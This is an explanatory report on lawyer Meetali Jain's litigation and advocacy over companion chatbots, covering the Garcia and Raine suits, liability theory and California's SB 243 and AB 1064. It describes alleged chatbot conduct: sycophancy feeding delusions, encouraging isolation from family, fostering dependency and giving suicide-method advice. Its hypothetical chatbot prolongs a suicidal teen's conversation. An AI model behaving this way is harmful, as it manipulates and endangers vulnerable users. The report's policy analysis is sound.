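# Meetali Jain's advocacy for companion-chatbot laws in California and Congress

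## Who is Meetali Jain, and what harm does she want the law to prevent?

Meetali Jain is a human rights lawyer who founded and directs the Tech Justice Law Project (TJLP), a non-profit organisation that sues technology companies and campaigns for laws to govern them. She is best known for lawsuits over companion chatbots, which are AI systems that hold human-like, continuing conversations and can serve as a friend, partner or confidant. TJLP brought the first US wrongful-death suit against a chatbot company, and some of its clients have since asked lawmakers for new laws. In a TJLP statement, Jain described people damaging their closest relationships, losing touch with reality, harming themselves or others, and in some cases taking their own lives. She attributes all these harms to the way companies design their products.

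### From policy work to the courts

Jain began her career representing people whom the US government accused of terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, including at Guantanamo Bay, according to Tech Justice Law's *Meet Our Team*. She then litigated human rights and immigration cases and taught law in the United States and South Africa. In 2017 she started working on online disinformation at Avaaz, a campaigning organisation, and in 2021 she moved to Reset Tech, where she focused on American technology law and policy.

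That work frustrated her. In the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's interview *EVAP Ep 50 Meetali Jain* (2025), she recalled that industry lobbyists defeated bills before they could pass, whichever party held the presidency. When a bill did pass, opponents immediately challenged it in court as unconstitutional. She concluded that much of the real work of holding companies to account was happening in the courts, and in 2023 she founded TJLP to support it. TJLP had a modest plan to help private lawyers and state attorneys general with existing cases by finding them experts and filing amicus briefs, which are written arguments from people outside a lawsuit.

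About a year in, Megan Garcia, a mother from Florida, contacted Jain. Garcia believed that a chatbot had sexually groomed her son, who had killed himself. Jain believes other lawyers had turned the case down because they expected the company to get it dismissed, according to TIME's *Meetali Jain* (2026). Jain had to look up what Character.AI was. Members of a youth organisation could tell her, and that organisation now leads a coalition on model legislation.

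The lawsuits then led Jain back to the legislatures she had given up on. Garcia had asked her state's attorney general, the Department of Justice and the Surgeon General for help and could find no law that made the company's conduct illegal, so her remaining option was to sue under older, general law. Jain told TIME, "I really see us as storytellers," and she now sees her clients' cases as a way to show lawmakers, as well as judges, how the harm happens.

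### The legal tools

Product liability law requires a maker to pay for harm caused by a defective product. The defect can be a flaw in the design or a missing warning. Under strict product liability, a court can hold the maker liable without proof of negligence or ill intent, as JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) explains. To prove negligence, the injured person must show that the maker failed to take reasonable care. Consumer protection law covers deceptive or unfair conduct in trade.

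Some statutes include a private right of action, which lets an injured person sue without waiting for a public official to act. Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act gave Garcia that right. Without such a provision, a person the statute was meant to protect may have to depend on an attorney general choosing to act.

A statute can also require precautions before anyone is hurt, and it applies to everyone within the legislature's territory. A judge uses existing law to rule on one dispute, usually after the injury. A trial judge's ruling does not bind judges in other cases, though it may persuade them. If the parties settle, the judge may never decide the main questions, as happened in Garcia.

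### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) recounts the facts as Garcia alleged them. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, began using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14 and the app was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly with characters based on figures from *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen, and the exchanges became romantic and sexual. According to the complaint, he was addicted within a couple of months. He withdrew to his bedroom and quit the basketball team. A therapist who didn't know about the app attributed his troubles to social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it, exchanged a few last messages with the character, whose replies asked him to come home, and killed himself.

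In October 2024, Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the app; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google. Both founders had worked at Google before leaving to start the company, and Google rehired them in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal. Garcia argued that the app was defective and lacked proper warnings, that the defendants had been negligent, and that they had deceived users with characters that insisted they were real people.

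The defendants moved to dismiss. At that stage, The Dispatch explains, a court considers only whether the plaintiff could win if everything she alleges is true. Garcia, a lawyer, had expected a fight over Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The companies instead relied chiefly on the First Amendment, arguing that users, as listeners, have a right to receive what the chatbot produces. They also argued that product liability didn't apply because the app was a service.

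In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let nearly all of the case proceed. Her reasoning on the second argument matters most for what Jain later asked of legislatures. Courts do not usually treat words and ideas as products, so Conway separated the content of the conversations from the design of the app. Garcia had complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, offered no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent content. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged defects, and that the app was a product to that extent. She also found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, because the defendants had released something that created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control.

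Conway held that Character Technologies could invoke its users' First Amendment rights, but that it had not explained why words strung together by a large language model count as speech. She was "not prepared to hold" that they do "at this stage". The Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) went much further, announcing that the First Amendment "does not apply here" and that the outputs are not protected speech, a question Conway had left open. It also reported that the founders were subject to the court's jurisdiction, although she had allowed them to contest it again after 90 days. Jain said in the Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability* that the ruling "sets a new precedent", which is true only in the looser sense of a first example. Critics thought Conway had already gone too far. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from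 the free-speech group FIRE, called her First Amendment analysis "cursory" and pointed out that defendants have no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately.

No higher court reviewed it. In January 2026 Character Technologies, its two founders and Google agreed to settle for an undisclosed sum. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen it. By then Character.AI had barred under-18s from open-ended chat.

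The settlement left the largest questions undecided, including whether a chatbot's output is protected speech, whether this app was defective, and whether its design caused Sewell's death. It also left open whether Google is liable for a product it did not sell and whether the founders could be sued in Florida. People still disagree about whether strict liability is wise. John McGinnis, a law professor quoted by JURIST, argues that courts see the visible injury but cannot weigh the benefits that a less cautious rule would allow, and so would discourage systems that do more good than harm. His objection has less force against Garcia's negligence claim, which depended on showing a lack of reasonable care.

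### The suits that followed

A similar case against Character.AI reached a federal court in Texas in December 2024, and TJLP represents two Texas families. It was also co-counsel in the August 2025 suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself. They say ChatGPT advised him on the method he used. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, denies liability for his death.

In November 2025 TJLP and the Social Media Victims Law Center, a law firm, filed seven more suits against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California state courts. Fortune (2025) reported that the suits concerned six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The suits allege, according to the Tech Justice Law Project (2025), that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a week to release its GPT-4o model before a rival product from Google, and that the model's design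 fostered dependency and delusion. The suits widened the range of people on whose behalf Jain was arguing. She told TIME that she had expected generative AI to harm children, but had not realised "how many other vulnerable people it would hurt". TJLP has continued to file such cases, most recently in October 2026.

### From attention to intimacy

Jain explained the underlying problem in Marketplace's *Can close connections with AI chatbots harm kids?* (2025). She argued that social media ran on an "attention economy", in which companies profit by keeping people looking. Chatbot makers, she said, have moved to an "intimacy economy", in which they offer the product as a remedy for loneliness and draw value from the user's attachment. She fears that these attachments will displace human relationships, especially for children who are still learning to form them. She said some adults are also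 at risk, including people who are disabled, neurodivergent, recovering from surgery or caring for a newborn, because they may be isolated and looking for company.

Jain's figures on use are limited, and she acknowledged that scientific ones did not yet exist. She said Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, boasted of an average of two hours a day on Character.AI while it raised money. Families who had spoken to TJLP reported six to eight hours, but heavy use is likely to be common in that group. She also cited an estimate, which she called anecdotal, that 60% of 20 million monthly users were between 13 and 25. That range includes adults, so it does not show how many minors used the app. The figures show that an investor regarded long sessions as a selling point, but they do not measure how many people come to harm.

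### Five design features

At a panel in October 2025, Jain divided the problem into five features. The internet scholar Zuckerman recorded them in his notes in *Govern or Be Governed*, so the wording is his.

She began with human-like presentation, which is meant to convince people that they are entering a relationship. Garcia's complaint cited characters that stutter or write "Uhm", and an ellipsis that imitates someone typing. The danger is that a user reads intention and affection into text that has neither behind it, and then acts on what the chatbot seems to want. A child is more likely to make that mistake, though the suits against OpenAI allege that adults make it too.

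Sycophancy, the second feature, means that the chatbot does not oppose a user's thoughts unless the user asks it to. A chatbot built to agree can strengthen a delusion or a plan for suicide that a friend would usually object to. One of the surviving plaintiffs alleges that ChatGPT's flattery fed a delusional disorder that put him in hospital for 63 days, according to TechRepublic's *Seven More Lawsuits Allege ChatGPT Drove Suicides, Psychosis*. In April 2025 OpenAI itself withdrew an update that it described as "overly supportive but disingenuous" (Lawdragon, 2026), which confirms that the flaw can occur, though not that it injured any particular plaintiff.

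Jain is also concerned about chatbots' memory. In her view, a system can create a sense of closeness by drawing on stored conversations, which add up to a psychiatric profile of the user. Garcia (2025) used the same phrase in her Senate testimony. The plaintiffs in the November suits allege that ChatGPT stored information about their emotional vulnerabilities and tailored its replies to keep them engaged. Memory also makes a chatbot more useful for ordinary work, so a law aimed at this feature has to distinguish harmless uses, such as recalling a recipe, from exploiting a user's confession of despair.

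The fourth feature is that the chatbot is tuned for long, repeated conversation. Jain compared this with social media's intermittent rewards, which arrive unpredictably and so keep people checking. Longer sessions take time from sleep, school and friends, and they give the other features more time to affect the user. According to the complaint, Sewell wrote in his journal that he could not go a single day without the Daenerys character.

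Last, the chatbot isolates users from the people around them. Jain likened this to textbook abuser behaviour, in which the abuser tells victims they don't need their parents because the abuser understands them better. The complaint in *Garcia* quotes a message asking Sewell not to entertain the romantic interest of other women. Hannah Madden, a plaintiff suing OpenAI, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her to leave her job and isolate herself from her family. If the allegations are right, this feature probably does the most damage, because it separates users from the people best placed to notice the other four. It is also the hardest to attribute to a design decision, since the other features could isolate users without any engineer intending it.

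Jain's focus on design explains why she objects to the word "companion". According to Zuckerman, she rejects it outright and prefers "chatbots" or "chatterboxes", meaning probabilistic algorithms that guess what to say next. "Companion" gives the product the human-like status it is designed to suggest, and draws attention away from the people who built it. Jain told Marketplace that there is no "independent being who can't be controlled", only decisions that developers made. Character.AI also rejects the label. In a statement to Marketplace, it described its business as "AI entertainment" and said that it was not among the companies connecting people to AI companions. Legislators adopted the term anyway, and each bill has had to define it.

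## Why does she prefer liability and design duties to voluntary safeguards?

If developers' choices cause the harm, as Jain believes, the law has to change those choices. Companies have mostly answered criticism with voluntary safeguards, which they can change or withdraw. Jain wants product liability to make companies pay for injuries that their designs cause. She also favours design duties, which are legal obligations to build products that avoid specified harms.

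### The incentive argument

When Marketplace asked Jain in March 2025 what guardrails she would like to see, she talked about incentives instead of listing features. She said companies needed an incentive "to design for safety and for privacy", because they faced effectively no repercussions and were designing "in a race to the bottom". Competition is part of the problem, because a company that shortens conversations for its users' sake may lose those users to a rival that doesn't.

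In autumn 2025, the Tech Justice Law Project (TJLP) endorsed the AI LEAD Act, a federal bill on product liability for AI. In TJLP's statement, Jain said a strong product liability law gives companies a reason to consider safety throughout design and development, "not only when products fail and things go wrong". People sue after they are injured, but a company that expects such suits can save money by fixing the design first. Lawfare explains the underlying theory, in which liability leads producers to take the precautions that cost less than the damage they prevent.

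Suppose a feature that prolongs teenagers' conversations earns a company $10 million a year and causes $15 million of injury. Without liability, the company keeps the $10 million and families bear the $15 million. If the company has to pay for the injuries, it is better off removing the feature. But if families recover only a fifth of their losses, because most never sue, the company pays $3 million and is better off keeping it.

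Jain is one of eight co-authors of *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a report by TJLP and two university centres that reviewed nearly 100 earlier court orders and settlements. The report concludes from cases against tobacco, drug and e-cigarette companies that damages alone are unlikely to make products much safer, because a rich company can absorb them. It cites a New Mexico jury's order that Meta pay $375 million for misleading consumers and endangering children, which is less than Meta takes in on an average day. It therefore recommends that courts also order design changes. For minors, it recommends a default version of the chatbot without human-mimicking features, because most people keep default settings and few turn on optional safety tools.

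Jain's distrust of voluntary measures predates her work on chatbots. She told the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect that in 2018 and 2019 she and her colleagues documented hate speech against Muslims in the Indian state of Assam and sent Facebook spreadsheets of harmful posts. Facebook might remove a third of them. It also offered to make her small non-profit a "trusted partner" in moderating content, which she found ridiculous given the company's resources. She came to see negotiating with such companies as "a fool's errand" and removing posts one by one as a game of Whack-a-Mole. She decided that the law should intervene earlier, at the design stage.

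She said in the same interview that she was "a fan of duties of care and loyalty". A duty of care requires reasonable steps to prevent harm, while a duty of loyalty generally requires a company not to put its own interests ahead of its users'. Jain likes these broad duties because legislators cannot foresee every way a product will hurt people, and she compared them to a doctor's duties to a patient. But she thought legislatures were unlikely to adopt them. She also acknowledged that some litigators consider a new duty redundant, or fear that it would be weaker than the one companies already owe consumers.

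### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI had voluntary safeguards before it barred minors from open-ended chat. In March 2025 it told Marketplace that it displayed disclaimers, showed a suicide-helpline message in certain cases, and gave under-18s a separate model with stricter filters and fewer characters.

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI went much further, promising to end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours a day and lower the limit every week or so (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Teenagers would still be able to make videos, stories and streams with the characters. To identify minors, the company planned to use its own age-estimating model and outside tools such as Persona, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*.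 It also promised to fund an AI Safety Lab. The ban took effect on schedule, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator.

Jain welcomed the decision as "a good first step" towards safer products, but said the company should have taken it before launch. In Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP Statement on Character.AI's New Age Restriction* (2025), she complained that the company had not explained how it would verify ages or protect privacy in the process. She also worried about the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young people who had become emotionally dependent on the product. The company had not ignored these problems altogether, since it had named some of its age-checking tools and planned to reduce access gradually, but less than four weeks is a short time to end an attachment. Age checks were also a weakness. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warned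 in a guide apparently written before the ban took effect that users supplied their own birth dates and could easily lie.

Her larger objection was that the ban "doesn't change any of the incentives to design these products differently", she said in Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). She said adults are susceptible to the same manipulation, and she expected the next wave of lawsuits to concern them. The company had restricted who could use the chatbot without promising to change the features that foster dependence, so users who turned 18 could start talking to the same characters it had judged unsuitable for minors.

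Jain is right about adults, but legal pressure had changed Character.AI's incentives regarding minors. The company cited questions from regulators as one reason for the ban, and it had announced earlier restrictions on the day Garcia sued, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer who represents families alongside TJLP, said that in 30 years of litigation he had never seen another company take responsibility in this way. The company's response supports Jain's belief that liability can change a product, but it also means that companies now faced repercussions, which she had said in March were absent. Karandeep Anand, the company's chief executive, worried that teenagers would move to less careful platforms and said the matter needed regulation.

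Customers can also push a company away from safer design. In August 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-5 after users complained that it had lost its conversational warmth, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025). Later that month Adam Raine's parents blamed that kind of warmth for their son's death, and in September OpenAI announced new protections for teenagers.

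### One conversation under four kinds of rule

In a hypothetical case, a 15-year-old tells a chatbot late one night that she can't see the point of going on. It answers affectionately, brings up something she told it last week and ends every message with a question, so she is still typing at two in the morning. When she says she might wake her mother, it replies that it understands her better than her mother does. She harms herself the next day.

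Under a voluntary policy, the company decides what its chatbot should do when a girl sends a worrying message, such as show her a helpline number or end the conversation. If its filter misses the message, or managers have switched the filter off because users disliked it, the company has broken only its own policy. The policy itself gives her parents no claim, though they might have one under consumer protection law if the company advertised a safeguard that didn't work.

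A disclosure rule would make the company tell a user that she is talking to software. It might also require break reminders, as California's SB 243 does every three hours for minors. An official enforcing the rule would only have to prove that the notice did not appear. But a company that shows the notice has complied, even if the chatbot's next message draws the user back in. Some of Jain's opponents also doubt that notices work. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, from a technology think tank that opposes duties of care, compares warning labels to the cookie banners that most people click through unread.

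A design duty would require a company to deal with a danger before a child opens the app. A specific duty might forbid messages that prolong a conversation after a minor mentions self-harm. A regulator could test for such messages with a dummy account and act before any child came to harm, and would have to prove only that the chatbot sent them. A general duty of care would also cover dangers legislators had not thought of, but the regulator would have to prove that the company's precautions were unreasonable. A child's parents could sue for breach of either duty only if the statute let them, and to win compensation they would usually have to prove that the breach caused the child's injury.

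In a product liability suit, the parents bear most of the burden of proof. They must show that the app counts as a product, that its design was defective and that the defect caused the injury. In many states they must also show that a safer design was feasible, such as one that stopped asking questions and urged her to wake her mother. Under strict liability, they don't have to prove carelessness. *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) explains that for negligence, a court weighs the foreseeable risk and severity of the harm against the burden of preventing it. The Raines rely on both theories. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, they argue that ChatGPT's design made its harmful replies foreseeable and that the lack of effective safeguards was a defect.

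An on-screen warning would not necessarily protect the company from such a suit. Tiffany Brown, a TJLP litigator, told the podcast Margin of Thought with Priten that the question is whether the company did enough and whether it could feasibly have done something else. She compared a chatbot disclaimer to a dealer's warning that a car sometimes doesn't work, which would not excuse the dealer if the car fell apart on the motorway.

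The suit comes too late to protect this girl, though it may protect others. A specific design duty could have protected her, but only if legislators had foreseen the danger. These limits are a good reason to want both liability and design duties. American law already combines the two for medicines, whose makers need regulators' approval before sale and can still be sued afterwards. TJLP has begun to ask for something similar, urging the Food and Drug Administration in October 2026 to regulate health chatbots as medical devices, according to Tech Justice Law's *Ensuring AI Safety*.

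### Self-regulation and free speech

Kathleen Farley, vice-president of litigation at the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, drew the opposite lesson from Character.AI's ban. She told Bloomberg Government that the ban was a "powerful" example of a company setting its own boundaries, and compared it to the age ratings that the film and video-game industries adopted for themselves. In her view, companies see how customers respond and decide for themselves what their products should do, and the First Amendment encourages such decisions because it lets private actors choose what they say and to whom.

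Jain replies that Character.AI acted only after "harming scores of young people". In Fairplay's *Statement on Character.AI’s Pledge to Prevent Kids from Using Its Chatbots* (2025), Josh Golin, who directs the children's advocacy group, wanted the law to hold every AI company to the same standard, because companies such as Instagram had usually broken the promises they made under pressure. Farley herself expected other companies to follow in response to government investigations and the public outcry that the litigation had generated. Her best example of self-regulation therefore depended on the outside pressure that Jain wants to strengthen.

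Free speech is a more serious problem when the government, rather than the company, sets the limits. ITIF argues that a law allowing officials to decide which content harms children would probably violate the First Amendment. In *Garcia*, the civil liberties groups Electronic Frontier Foundation and Center for Democracy and Technology urged higher courts to consider users' right to receive information from chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Companies Should Be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*.

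Jain proposes regulating how companies design and deploy their products rather than regulating content. She told the Global Centre that Supreme Court justices from both political camps had hinted that content amplified by algorithms might not always receive full First Amendment protection. TJLP argues on its website that automated persuasion can undermine freedom of thought, and that conduct that would be illegal for a person should not become immune because software carries it out.

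Design is easier to separate from content for some features than for others. A rule about age checks or stored memories need not concern what the chatbot says, but sycophancy exists only in its words, and ITIF points out that a reply one user finds polite may seem sycophantic to another. Even the ban on prolonging the 15-year-old's conversation would be a rule about which messages the company may send her. Judge Conway's ruling in *Garcia* did not settle how far the First Amendment protects such messages.

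### Proving defect and causation

Unlike a faulty brake, which tends to fail the same way each time, a chatbot can give different answers to the same question, so its maker can argue that a harmful reply was a rare accident and not a defect. A distressed teenager may also have other reasons for despair, such as illness or trouble at home. AI Frontiers argues that it may be premature to rely heavily on liability while models behave unpredictably, judges lack technical expertise and nobody agrees on what counts as reasonable protection.

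Jain does not appear to have answered this objection in detail for chatbots. Her closest response is a remark about social media in her Global Centre interview. She said companies love to say that nobody can prove one thing caused another, but that what unfolds online soon unfolds offline. That shows one event followed another, which would not be enough to prove what caused a particular child's injury.

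Brown answered on the podcast that a publisher could hardly predict that a book would bring on a mental health crisis, whereas a company that makes a chatbot imitate human emotion can foresee the danger to a 12-year-old. That foreseeability helps to establish negligence, but the plaintiff must still prove causation. The chatbot's varying replies are a more manageable problem, because the plaintiff can argue that the defect was a missing safeguard. Experts could run the same conversation hundreds of times and count how often the chatbot discourages the user from seeking help. A jury would see from the saved messages what the girl read and when, but would still have to decide whether she would have harmed herself anyway.

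Companies may respond to lawsuits even if plaintiffs would struggle to win them. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, says courts have not settled whether AI is a product, but the economics of a case change sharply once a judge lets it proceed. Jurors then consider familiar questions about whether the company could have foreseen the harm and whether its design was reasonable. The risk of a trial gives companies a reason to be careful, but the amount they pay may depend more on how a jury is likely to react than on how much harm their product did.

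### The cost to useful products

ITIF also argues that a duty of care is so vague that it would invite expensive, frivolous lawsuits. To avoid them, companies might block conversations about suicide, eating disorders or sexuality that help some young people. ITIF cites a study in which one in eight adolescents used chatbots for mental health advice. The cheapest way to avoid being sued over the 15-year-old might be to end the conversation as soon as she mentions despair, even if nobody else is awake to talk to her. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* raises a similar concern about the AI LEAD Act, and suggests that existing product liability law may already cover these injuries.

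In her statement endorsing that bill, Jain replied that liability would promote responsible innovation and build the public trust that AI needs, but she offered no evidence for this. Legal scholar Gordon-Tapiero gives a fuller defence in *A Liability Framework for AI Companions*. She acknowledges that these products provide friendship and emotional support, and argues that courts can gradually work out what makes a companion chatbot defective, so that companies have a reason to build safer ones and users keep the benefits. The drawback is that companies would not know the standard in the early years, when they would be most tempted to block too much.

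A specific design duty would reduce that temptation because companies would know what they had to change. If the law required the default version for minors that Chapman and colleagues recommend, the girl could keep asking for help at two in the morning, but the chatbot would no longer present itself as someone who loved her. The company would still have to decide what the chatbot should say to her about suicide.

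## What did California's SB 243 and AB 1064 propose, and where did Jain stand?

In September 2025, California's legislature passed two bills on companion chatbots. SB 243, by State Senator Steve Padilla, mainly required companies to give notices and have a plan for responding to users who mention suicide. AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have stopped companies from offering minors a chatbot that could foreseeably harm them in certain ways. This was closer to the design duties Jain favours, and TJLP supported the bill. On 13 October, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064.

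### SB 243

SB 243 applies to anyone who offers a companion chatbot platform to a user in California. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT can qualify, whatever its maker calls it. The definition excludes customer-service and workplace bots, some smart speakers, and video-game characters that cannot discuss subjects such as self-harm or sex.

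Some of the duties protect every user. If a reasonable person would be fooled into thinking the chatbot was human, the operator must make clear that it is not. The operator may not run the chatbot without a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must publish the details. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service if they express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Operators must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

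If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them they are talking to AI and, by default, remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. That rule does not clearly cover sexual role-play in text, which Megan Garcia alleged in her son's case. In January 2026 Padilla proposed SB 300, which dropped the word "visual" from the rule and required operators to prevent such material outright, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026).

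All these duties except the annual report began on 1 January 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Newsom signs bill to protect minors from ‘unregulated’ AI chatbots*. From 1 July 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year and what protocols they use.

SB 243 has a private right of action, so someone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, legal costs and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. If a missing crisis referral led to a $40,000 hospital bill, the family could claim the whole bill. An injured user who could not prove a financial loss could still claim $1,000 per violation. The law also leaves an operator's other legal duties in place, so complying with it does not excuse a company from a product liability suit.

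### AB 1064

AB 1064 defined a companion chatbot more narrowly. According to the final text in AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025), the system had to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering earlier conversations to personalise later ones, asking unprompted emotional questions, and sustaining a dialogue about personal matters. The bill protected Californians under 18.

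A company could not offer them such a chatbot unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of any of the following:

- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
- offering therapy without professional supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help from a professional or suitable adult
- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law
- engaging in sexual interactions with the child
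- putting validation of the user's beliefs or desires ahead of accuracy or the child's safety
- optimising engagement at the expense of these safeguards

This test concerned what the chatbot could do, however careful the company had been. If a filter caught 999 of every 1,000 replies that encouraged self-harm, the company could argue in a negligence case that its filter was reasonable. Under AB 1064, the state could answer that the company knew some replies would get through, so the chatbot was still foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm. Because the bill was vetoed, no court ever decided how strictly to read "foreseeably capable."

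The attorney general could seek a civil penalty of $25,000 for each violation. A child who suffered actual harm, or a parent acting for that child, could sue for compensation and punitive damages. The bill did not define what counted as one violation. If each child who was offered the chatbot counted as one, a company with 1,000 such users would face a penalty of $25 million.

Jain's litigation had reached lawmakers as she had hoped. The bill's opening findings described the Garcia and Raine cases, attributed the harm to design choices, and criticised several features on Jain's list, including personalisation based on stored conversations and techniques for prolonging use.

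### One conversation under both bills

Suppose the 15-year-old in the earlier hypothetical case lives in California. She told a chatbot about her despair in a conversation that lasted from 11 p.m. to 2 a.m., and she harmed herself the next day.

Under SB 243, the company's protocol should have identified her remark as suicidal and referred her to a crisis service. If the company knew she was a child, it also had to tell her that she was talking to AI and, at two o'clock, remind her to take a break. The chatbot could then have continued, because SB 243 doesn't prohibit prolonging a conversation or turning a child away from her mother. If she had given a false birth date and the company believed it, the company would not have had to remind her to take a break. Her parents could sue under the statute if the crisis referral never appeared and she was injured as a result. If the company had met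 all its duties, her parents would have to rely on older law.

AB 1064 would have barred the company from offering her a chatbot that was foreseeably capable of such a conversation. The chatbot's claim to understand her better than her mother did might count as discouraging her from seeking help from a suitable adult, and its constant questions might count as putting engagement ahead of her safety. The attorney general could have sued before she was hurt, using test conversations as evidence. Her parents could have sued afterwards, but would have had to prove that the violation caused her injury. From 2027, the company would have had to reasonably determine that she was not a child, so a false birth date would not necessarily have protected it.

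### The September amendments

An earlier version of SB 243, from July 2025, was stronger. It required regular independent audits and a reminder every three hours for all users, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025). It also required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use. That provision addressed the kind of intermittent reward Jain had compared to social media.

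The provision was also legally risky. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that it restricted speech and would face strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025). By September, the bill no longer included it. The amendments of 4 September then limited the three-hour reminders to known minors, replaced the audits with self-reporting, and exempted some video games and smart speakers, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025). The July version would also have required operators to report how often a chatbot itself brought up suicide, but the final law requires them to count only their own crisis referrals.

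On 5 September lawmakers cut AB 1064 too, removing its whistleblower protections and its limits on training AI with children's data, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025). An earlier version described by the California Senate Judiciary Committee covered chatbots that could foreseeably cause a child to form a harmful emotional attachment. The final list of prohibited behaviour did not mention attachment, the central harm in Jain's account of the "intimacy economy".

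The changes to SB 243 split its supporters. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, withdrew its support days before the final vote, as did the Tech Oversight Project and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics. Mothers Against Media Addiction also stopped supporting the bill. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* that the paediatricians feared the bill would mislead parents into thinking their children were protected. Padilla replied that he would have liked the strongest possible protections but needed a bill that the legislature would pass and the governor would sign. Two people briefed on the talks told Lima-Strong that lawmakers had consulted Newsom's office on the amendments.

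TJLP publicly supported AB 1064. Common Sense Media's *Kids’ Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064* (2025) named it among more than two dozen organisations backing the bill, but includes no statement from Jain. TJLP is not on the legislature's official list of supporters from the same day, but this probably means little, because the list also omits Tech Oversight California, which campaigned openly for the bill.

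TJLP's position on SB 243 is unclear from the legislative record. The April and July analyses do not list TJLP among the bill's supporters or opponents, and Lima-Strong does not name it among the groups that withdrew. Garcia testified for SB 243, but her testimony does not establish what her lawyers thought of it. Jain's general preference for design duties also does not show whether she considered the bill a useful first step or, like the groups that withdrew, a false reassurance.

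### Lobbying, signature and veto

Several technology groups had opposed both bills, but after the amendments some came to favour SB 243 as an alternative to AB 1064. Adam Kovacevich, who leads the Chamber of Progress, called SB 243 "practical, targeted, and workable". But TechNet, another trade association, still had concerns about SB 243, and the American Innovators Network asked Newsom to veto both bills.

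Andreessen Horowitz, the investor that had boasted of Character.AI's two-hour sessions, led the American Innovators Network with Y Combinator, a start-up incubator. Lima-Strong found that the network spent over $50,000 in three months on more than 90 advertisements about California politics. Over two dozen attacked AB 1064, with warnings that it would "hurt classrooms". In the first half of 2025, four industry groups active on the two bills reported spending nearly $500,000 on lobbying in California, about five times as much as Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight California combined. Those totals include lobbying on other bills and leave out the final months, when lobbying was probably heaviest.

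Both bills still passed easily. The Assembly approved SB 243 by 59 votes to 1 and the Senate by 33 to 3, according to LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025). AB 1064 passed the Senate by 31 to 6 and the Assembly by 60 to 8. Each author supported the other's bill and hoped Newsom would sign both.

In his veto message, Newsom supported AB 1064's goal but argued that its restrictions were so broad that they "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products (California Legislature, *Governor's Veto*, 2025). He wrote that adolescents had to learn to use AI safely because it was already shaping the world. He pointed to SB 243 as existing protection and promised to work on another bill the following year. However, he overstated SB 243's protections by writing that operators had to prevent chatbots from producing sexually explicit material for minors. The law requires only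 reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images and direct encouragement of sexual conduct.

### Breadth, access and age checks

AB 1064's definition of a companion chatbot included general-purpose chatbots that simulate a relationship, and the legislature's analysis shows that this was deliberate. Adam Raine had used ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not sell as a companion, so a law limited to products marketed for companionship would not have covered his case, which did much to win support for the bill. Kovacevich argued that almost any AI tool would fit the definition, but that goes too far, because a translation app that never asks about the user's feelings would fall outside it.

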